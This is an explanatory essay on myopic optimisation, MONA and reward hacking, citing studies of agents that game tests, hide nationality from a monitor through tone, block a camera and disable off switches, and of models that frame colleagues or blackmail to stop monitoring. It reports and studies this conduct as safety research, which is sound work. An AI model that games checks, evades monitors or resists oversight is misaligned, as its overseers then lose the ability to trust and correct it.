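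The same problem is harder to avoid when people rate text. A robot's overseer can rate the suggestion "push the block" without anyone pushing a block. But a person has to read a chatbot's reply to rate it, and a manipulative reply can affect that person even if the chatbot never sends it to a user. The query then corrupts its own rating, as the action does in the coupled algorithm.

A reply can also earn a misleading rating without manipulating anyone. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines how training on human feedback can reinforce a model's existing biases, such as a tendency to promote a brand. A key cause is a correlation between bias and quality. If a model's better answers also promote the brand, raters who choose them for their quality reinforce the promotion too. Sampling queries independently would leave that correlation in place, because the quality and the bias belong to the same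 reply.

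## Combining a short horizon with far-sighted approval

The can-collecting robot with $\gamma = 0$ never recharges, because recharging leads to reward only later. An overseer who knows this could add a bonus to the robot's immediate reward for going home to recharge. The robot would then recharge, even though its training still counted only the next reward. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) generalizes this approach by replacing future reward with the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be. A Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2025 in *MONA*.

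The team wanted to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Designers usually respond to a hack by changing the reward, but they have to notice it first, and that may be hard. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Go defines winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack. The overseer may be unable to tell which, so MONA gives up such discoveries in order to avoid the hacks.

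### The two objectives

In state $S_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $A_t$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T\big].$$

MONA trains it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^I_{t+1} + R^A_{t+1}\big].$$

Here $R^I$ is the environment's immediate reward, and $R^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The estimate can come from people, hand-written rules or another AI system. The overseer can do extensive research before making the estimate, but must not use the observed results of the action.

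Suppose the one-session news recommender gets such an approval on top of today's clicks. One overseer doesn't know that articles shift opinions and gives both articles an approval of 0.50. Another foresees the shift, considers it harmful and gives the partisan article only 0.35. A third makes no forecast, but waits for the next session and enters its actual clicks as the approval.

| Approval | Balanced | Partisan |
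|---|---|---|
| None | **0.56** | 0.55 |
| Overseer unaware of the shift | **1.06** | 1.05 |
| Overseer who foresees the shift | **1.06** | 0.90 |
| Next session's actual clicks | 1.06 | **1.14** |

The overseer's forecast deters the shift. Because the overseer makes the forecast before opinions change, it doesn't give the recommender an incentive to control them, as a penalty on measured opinions would. The unaware overseer does not deter the shift, and the recommender then avoids the partisan article only because that article gets slightly fewer clicks today.

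### Which incentives remain

*MONA* divides reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one undesired action gets a high reward. In a multi-step hack, at least two steps are necessary for the high return. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows which incentives each objective creates when the agent chooses one action. The paper numbers states inconsistently, with $s_i$ as the state before the action in its objectives and the state after it in the theorem. The version below uses $S_{t+1}$ for the state that $A_t$ leads to.

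- With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, from $S_{t+1}$ and $R_{t+1}$ to the end of the episode.
- With MONA, it can have one on $S_{t+1}$, $R^I_{t+1}$ and $R^A_{t+1}$, but not on any state or reward after those.

The proof applies the path criterion. With ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward $R_k$ counts, and the diagram contains the path

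$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to \dots \to S_k \to R_k .$$

With MONA, the paths $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R^I_{t+1}$ and $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R^A_{t+1}$ remain. By the single-step horizon result, states from $S_{t+2}$ onwards are not on any path to a utility node.

As with any use of the path criterion, the theorem is conclusive only when it rules incentives out, which it can do only if no arrow runs from $S_{t+2}$ or any later state into the approval.

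The approval is still a utility node, so the agent can gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, but not by using today's action to make deception easier tomorrow.

### Tests that are too easy

The team compared the two objectives in three environments. In each, both agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

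In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem. A frozen copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness, but did not rate how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

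Over ten random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of this reward than MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, its agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem by calling Python's sorting function. It had also tried easy tests during training, but the reward for passing them was never credited to the step in which it wrote them.

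The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its exploration and learning in subtle ways.

### Hidden nationality

The second environment used the same model to judge invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Then, seeing only this summary, the agent accepted or rejected the application. A decision earned +1 if it matched the answer on file and −1 if it didn't.

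The researchers set the correct answers so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Over five seeds, MONA came close to that limit and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

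To find out how the ordinary agent did it, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, leaving even the answer on file the same. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it said she was English.

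An accident in one run suggests that the monitor wasn't what made the agent convey nationality indirectly. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training and therefore rarely tried it.

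They also checked whether the hack required two coordinated steps by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini model. Early in training, the slanted summaries swayed the frozen model almost as much as they swayed the agent. Later, the agent did much better with its own summaries than the frozen model did, which suggests that the agent had learned both to write the signal and to read it.

These two experiments are stronger evidence for the short horizon than for far-sighted approval, because their first-step rewards involved little forecasting. The rewards were a check that tests were correct and a ban on mentioning nationality.

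The appendix to *MONA* also reports an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained that way tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in the size of their opening bids, but then went back to bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA.

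### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

Here the researchers could vary the horizon from 1 step to all 50. They took the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. With perfect approval, the one-step agent didn't hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

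Training without approval also required a longer horizon, but it led to less hacking than training with very noisy approval.

A short horizon might prevent hacking only because the agent never happens to try it. To test this, the researchers started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This supports the researchers' claim that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

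### When the approval uses the outcome

Forecasting is difficult, so designers may be tempted to use a model to simulate what follows the agent's action. The team tried this with the loan applications. A frozen model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still trained myopically, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen model. Changing the applicants' nationality confirmed that nationality affected the decisions.

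The diagram shows why. Let $D'$ be the frozen model's decision and $R'$ the reward for it. The approval for the summary now depends on what happens later:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to D' \to R' \to R^A_{t+1}.$$

This adds the kind of arrow that the proof of Theorem 3.1 rules out. Freezing the model removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but the agent can still gain by influencing the frozen model. Strictly speaking, it has an incentive to influence a trial decision rather than the decision it would make itself. If designers instead wait for the real outcome, the agent has an incentive to influence the real later states.

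The paper's most important result for lasting effects is that an approval based on what happened a month later gives a one-step optimiser a horizon of a month. Any change that lasts until the measurement can then help it score. If the recommender's table is filled in with the next session's clicks, the recommender again prefers the partisan article and again has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions.

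*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Errors in that prediction |
| Predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | Errors in a less restrictive prediction |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor anticipates but the overseer doesn't recognise |
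| Finishes the task in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | Ways to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator, and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the AI finish the task for real, and uses the result | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

The team expects that predicting the action's value will often be the right choice. But a forecast of reward is not enough, even if it comes from a prediction market. Someone the designers trust also has to understand why the action is useful. Otherwise, traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why its predicted reward was high.

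### The 2026 reproduction

The only direct follow-up so far seems to be Heath's reproduction and extension of Camera Dropbox, published in March 2026. He reran the simpler version of the experiment, in which the agent calculates the value of every state. For the neural-network version, he analysed the DeepMind team's released data, in which ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. MONA with perfect approval never hacked and almost always did the intended task. The released data match the paper, but these figures don't come from new training runs.

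The new part replaced perfect approval with several imperfect kinds, including approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. Heath varied the horizon (1 or 4 steps), the number of examples (512 or 2,048), the calibration method and the training length.

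No agent with learned approval reverted to frequent hacking. But even the best one, which had a one-step horizon and 512 examples, rarely did the task, so it may have been too incompetent to hack. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one random seed. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have produced either competent behaviour or hacking. His classifiers also learned from examples of hacks, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise them.

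### What a short horizon costs

MONA doesn't help with hacks that take a single step. For example, a chatbot that flatters its user gets its reward at once. In the programming environment, the agent could, in one step, write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The MONA paper argues that such hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, but detecting them still depends on the overseer.

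*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that much reward hacking can occur within a single step. The researchers trained a conversational model to score well on a reward model, first one reply at a time and then over whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the reward kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Some tricks, such as asking several questions at once, appeared in both cases, so shortening the horizon from a conversation to a reply would not have removed them. The paper also notes that training on the next reply is known to improve that reply at the expense of the whole conversation, which is the kind of loss that far-sighted approval is supposed to prevent.

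How much performance MONA sacrifices depends on the approval. *MONA* proves that if the approval equals the expected later reward under an optimal policy, the agent's own policy is optimal. If it equals the expected later reward under some expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. This is because the agent always picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, and by a standard result, a policy that does this in every state can't do worse than the expert's. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the people it learns from, as measured by the specified reward. But the team thinks a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

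For this reason, the team advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. It considered their risks limited and recommended better monitoring first. That judgement looks less sound since the attack on Hugging Face. The team also describes a weakness of monitoring. Suppose an agent trained to make money online starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If designers penalise the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because an overseer who didn't suspect the purpose of the compression would still see no benefit in it.

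MONA also does not rule out multi-step hacks. Suppose an agent considers only two steps of reward and a hack takes five. If the first three steps earn high reward for other reasons, the agent may take them and then be close enough to find the last two. The team thinks that agents are unlikely to stumble into long hacks this way. That seems too optimistic when the early steps of a hack also help with the task, as getting an administrator's password or gaining an operator's trust would. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that had learned other goals might still plan a long hack.

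### Choosing the step and the horizon

Designers have to decide what counts as one step, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. *MONA* recommends the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely too small for the agent to do something unacceptable within it. A more capable agent can do more in one step, so its steps have to be shorter, and nobody knows how short they would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

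They can also let the agent optimise over a few steps before the approval takes over. With a horizon of $h$ steps, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^I_{t+1} + \gamma R^I_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} R^I_{t+h} + R^A_{t+h}\big].$$

Setting $h = 1$ gives MONA. A larger $h$ usually makes the agent more capable and leaves more room for multi-step hacks. In a small problem constructed to show an exception, a one-step agent earns the best possible total, 91, while a two-step agent is drawn onto a path that ends at −91.

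When $h$ is above 1, rewards beyond the current action's horizon affect its value by influencing what the agent does next. If $h = 3$, for example, training adjusts the next action for rewards that extend one step beyond those that count for the current action. The team considers this effect hard to predict, but probably less harmful than optimising for the distant rewards directly.

The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of Camera Dropbox with four boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they have to choose a horizon shorter than the longest one they think is safe.

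## Checking that training produces the agent in the diagram

A designer can set $\gamma = 0$ and still get a system that acts to get later rewards. Some other part of the training process may reward effects across episodes, or the trained policy may have learned goals that nobody rewarded. The diagram shows neither problem, because it represents an objective, and reading it as a description of the system means assuming that the system pursues that objective.

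### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivised episode, the period over which training actually optimises, from the intuitive episode, any natural-seeming unit that designers decide to reward at the end, such as a game of chess. If training runs from January to July, events after July cannot influence an update, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter.

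For example, in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the calculations behind one predicted word also feed into later predictions, so training rewards those calculations for helping with the later words too. Someone who treats each word as a separate episode could therefore wrongly conclude that training never rewards the model for thinking ahead.

Carlsmith also describes an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving the next day's agent a reward of 10. The designers call each day an episode. Whether the agent learns to give depends on the training algorithm.

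### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. Their "present" is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes gains beyond the horizon. In their terms, the one-session recommender has a present incentive to shift opinions, which myopic training is supposed to keep hidden.

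In the test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Each step counts as an episode, so a myopic agent should defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failing the test because the agent gives up immediate reward for later reward.

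An ordinary policy-gradient learner with $\gamma = 0$ passes this check. If the agent cooperated last time, it gets a bonus of 1 whichever choice it makes now, so the bonus doesn't affect the expected update, just as the offset doesn't in decoupled approval. Carlsmith wondered whether an agent that unexpectedly starts in a good episode would have its current behaviour reinforced, including the habit of cooperating. Individual updates can do this, but the bonus's effects cancel on average.

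### Selection across episodes

The result changes when designers add a second layer of optimisation. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In the experiment, each learner trained with $\gamma = 0$, and the selection step used only each learner's reward on the last step before selection. Agents still often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

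Part of the explanation is that an agent that cooperated earlier starts its last step with the bonus. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step. In that case, a lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once, and selection may copy it. After that, its own earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, so selection tends to replace it. Selection favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated before.

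The constructed recommender could fail in the same way. Suppose a company runs many copies, trains each one only on the current session's clicks, and after the second session keeps the copies with the most clicks in that session. Copies that showed the balanced article average 0.50 second-session clicks, and copies that showed the partisan article average 0.59. Selection therefore favours partisan articles, although each copy's training favours balanced ones. A diagram of one copy accurately represents that copy's training, but a diagram of the whole process would need another decision node for the choice of which copies to keep, with second-session clicks as its utility.

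A system that only makes predictions can also learn to influence what it predicts. In another of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them stops the other from varying at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Learners kept guessing zero under ordinary training, but often didn't under population-based training with many learners.

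In their simulated news service, which Farquhar and colleagues later used, population-based training made recommenders more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. A weak system might therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

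Outer loops can arise unintentionally. Carlsmith points out that researchers also apply selection pressure when they try several training methods and keep the most successful one, though he expects this pressure to be much weaker than gradient descent's. The forum post *ai mistake seeding* describes a hypothetical chatbot that scores better for correcting a mistake than for answering correctly the first time. If training rewards only the last reply, it doesn't reinforce the earlier mistake. Repeated selection among whole models could still favor making such mistakes, because models that plant them would have more to correct.

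### Q-learning and a partial remedy

Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ can fail the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. It estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards the agent got for it. While the agent is cooperating, it usually gets 0, because it usually cooperated on the previous step too. If it switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 for each further defection, until its estimate for defecting is no higher than its estimate for cooperating. The two averages come from different circumstances, and a similar mismatch is why decoupled Q-learning needs a correction.

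Krueger and colleagues found that the agent went on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they gave it a made-up memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that preparation, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

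Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage in selection. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases with ten learners and selection at every step. All the Q-learning agents passed with context swapping. It didn't help in the news simulation, probably because different groups of users developed different interests, so the copies were no longer interchangeable.

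### How algorithms respond to intervention

Algorithms can also differ in which parts of the environment they take into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are sometimes changed before they take effect, for example because a supervisor overrides them.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

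| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves | Exploits | 3 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced these policies. The rewards leave out the 10 per cent of cases in which chance sends the agent to the other place. The policies differ because the algorithms learn differently. Q-learning values an action as if the agent could take the best action afterwards, while virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will take whatever action its policy picks. Neither accounts for the supervisor, and Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that are actually taken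 next, so it accounts for later interventions but ignores the one on the current action. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep the versions that get the most reward, even if those versions behave well only to fool the supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious. But the same blindness can be harmful. In another environment, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its later actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided it. In a third environment, where a supervisor could switch the agent off, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while the other two disabled it. The same feature of an algorithm can thus determine both whether an agent guards against lasting damage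 to itself and whether it resists interruption.

An analyst therefore has to diagram the problem that the algorithm solves, and that diagram may leave out arrows that exist in the world. In these experiments, the diagram has to include the supervisor for evolution strategies but not for Q-learning.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

A policy trained only on immediate reward may still choose actions for their later consequences. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which only immediate reward shapes the policy, from myopic cognition, in which the policy itself aims only at immediate results. The essay notes that nobody has defined myopic cognition precisely.

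Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded in training for the number of gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the rewards do not favour the short-term one. Training works against the longer-term goal only where pursuing it reduces the number of coins collected within the ten minutes, and even then the goal may survive if the reduction is small. Other features of training, such as a tendency towards simpler goals, could determine which goal the model learns.

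He adds a case relevant to far-sighted approval, in which overseers immediately reward a model for actions they expect to increase a company's long-term profit. If they judge well, the policy that earns the most immediate reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. The horizon is still short by the path criterion, since no later outcome affects the reward, but rewards based on the overseers' forecasts would have trained the model to pursue later outcomes.

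*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the distinction with a button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. The designers want an agent that always presses, because refusing means giving up reward now for more later, much as a deceptive model might behave well in training to gain influence afterwards. The essay assumes an agent that wants only its current episode's reward, and describes several ways it might still refuse.

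- The agent may expect earlier versions of itself to reason as it does. If it refuses, they probably refused too, which spares it the loss of 10 at a cost of 1. This reasoning makes refusal look 9 better, even though the agent's choice has no causal effect on its predecessors.
- The agent may not know when it is acting. Suppose pressing costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000 instead. If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that it is one of them, pressing is worth $1 - 10p$, so it refuses when $p$ exceeds 10 per cent.
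- The agent may be myopic about something other than reward. An agent whose only immediate goal is not to press the button is perfectly myopic and never presses it.

The path criterion covers only what an agent's decision can cause, so it doesn't cover an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its predecessors. These cases are speculative and require an agent that reasons about its own situation in some detail. One commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient training would teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in this way if it included enough such dilemmas. Another thinks it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce myopic cognition by rewarding behaviour alone, and that designers would have to shape how the model works internally.

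Myopic cognition also wouldn't stop an agent from manipulating its overseer for immediate approval. The essay's example, adapted from one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is an agent that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer can't judge the novel without reading it and perhaps being persuaded. The horizon result rules out one reason training would reward later effects, but it doesn't establish what goals a trained policy has.

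### When reward hacking generalises

The most direct evidence that policies acquire unrewarded tendencies comes from language models that learn to cheat on programming tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models trained to reward hack in its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent, and say it included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces much broader misbehaviour.

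Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because Anthropic's models and environments aren't public. So Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their programming environment had three loopholes, such as ending the program before any test ran. Some models read about the loopholes in their instructions, along with a request not to use them. Others first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes.

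All four models learned to hack under most settings with the instructions, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone. Broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs that Golechha and colleagues singled out as most misaligned, the average rate across the evaluations was between 4 and 6.4 per cent with the instructions, and between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent with the documents alone for the models that hacked. Most of the increase with the documents alone came from a single evaluation, Frame Colleague.

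In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed, and compared it with models trained on a version without loopholes. Over five runs, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment measure from 0 to 1. Models that never learned to hack showed no comparable rise. A third group, trained with an instruction saying that hacking was acceptable in this case, hacked just as readily, but its scores stayed close to those of the models that didn't hack. The reward and the horizon were the same with and without the instruction, so a diagram of the objective couldn't have predicted the difference.

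Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the effect by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after the model learned to hack, the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how it will generalise from learning that behaviour.

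Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no generalisation of this kind. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on many varied coding environments without hints or documents, and let the models discover the hacks themselves. One hack replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated in some new environments, but often stopped after one attempt or overlooked obvious loopholes. Scores on the six misalignment evaluations from Anthropic's study stayed around zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed an evaluation about monitoring, as it had before the training.

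Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. They suggest that documents about hacking may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait with sinister associations. But in the other studies, models that got only hints in their instructions also showed some broader misbehaviour, so the documents can't be the whole explanation. Differences between models, environments and training settings might also matter. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is. It seems that learning to hack can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task, and that nobody can yet predict when it will.

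### Acting for payoffs after the episode

Two of these evaluations are also relevant to whether models act for effects that training never counted. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that learns from emails that the company will expand its AI trading programme if regulators catch one more human manager breaking the rules. The model can fabricate a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In both scenarios, the benefit to the AI would come after the conversation ends.

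| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

The figures come from Golechha and colleagues, and the instruction rows show runs trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training rewarded the models for passing tests and using the right format, so the reward can't have directly taught them to frame anyone.

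We can't tell from these rates whether the models framed a colleague in order to expand the trading programme. A model that had become generally malicious, or that followed where the story seemed to lead, might do the same. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need a version of the story in which framing the colleague doesn't benefit the AI.

### A test procedure

Checking a system requires two kinds of experiment. Retraining it under changed conditions shows what the training process rewards. Changing the conditions after training shows what the trained policy responds to, but only if the policy can observe the change. A language model, for example, can observe a change by reading about it.

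The first check is to train the constructed recommender twice, once on one session's clicks and once on two sessions' clicks, with the same readers, starting network and amount of data. According to the diagram, the one-session version should show the balanced article and the two-session version the partisan one. If both show the balanced article, the recommender hasn't learned to use the shift in opinions even with the longer horizon, so the short-horizon version's good behaviour proves little about the effect of the horizon. If both show the partisan article, the shift may be a side effect, or later clicks may be reaching the training process in some other way.

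The margins have to be large enough to detect. If each session brings one click or none, an experimenter needs about 39,000 sessions per article to tell 0.56 from 0.55 at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. It would be easier to build a test environment in which the articles differ more.

The next check is to cut one causal path. If second-session clicks no longer depend on opinions, the two-session recommender should switch to the balanced article after retraining, as it does when the shift probability is zero. Restoring the path should bring the partisan article back. If the recommender doesn't switch, either something other than the opinions is making the partisan article more rewarding, or training hasn't found the best policy. For a trained language model, the experimenter could rewrite Frame Colleague so that the company expands the programme whatever happens to the managers,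 changing as little else as possible. A fall in the framing rate would suggest that the model had been acting to bring about the expansion. The nationality swap in the MONA experiments worked in a similar way.

In a third experiment, a lasting change increases reward only in later episodes, and the experimenter raises the size of that increase step by step. The table gives the expected clicks when training counts clicks from one session, but the company may also select among copies by their clicks in the second session.

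| Second-session clicks of a reader whose opinions shifted | First session: balanced, partisan | Second session: balanced, partisan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.56**, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.8 | **0.56**, 0.55 | 0.50, **0.59** |
| 1.0 | **0.56**, 0.55 | 0.50, **0.65** |

If training counts only the first session, the share of partisan articles shouldn't change from row to row. A rising share means later clicks are affecting training, and the experimenter can then turn off the outer loops one at a time to find the source. The test has to include the whole process as the company runs it, including any selection among versions and any retraining on the system's own data, because whether Krueger and colleagues' learners passed depended on the population size and how often selection occurred.

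A constant share is reassuring only if the recommender has tried the partisan article often enough to learn from it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which language models had to abandon a familiar action when it stopped working. When the researchers made such switches rare in the models' earlier training data, reinforcement learning didn't discover them and made them even rarer. Some runs should therefore start from a policy that already shows partisan articles, as the MONA team did with a network that always blocked the camera. If training removes that habit no matter how large the later payoff, the result is much stronger than if the habit never appears.

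A test for tampering compares the system with a baseline that gets the same task but can't gain by interfering with its reward. In the Unlock Door experiment, the baseline was the non-embedded agent. For language models, it is a model given the same training with the loopholes closed. One of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo 7B runs had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent, among the highest they found, but the model trained without loopholes had also become slightly more misaligned. The overall increase was therefore less clearly significant than it would seem from the raw rate, although the increase in framing colleagues remained significant.
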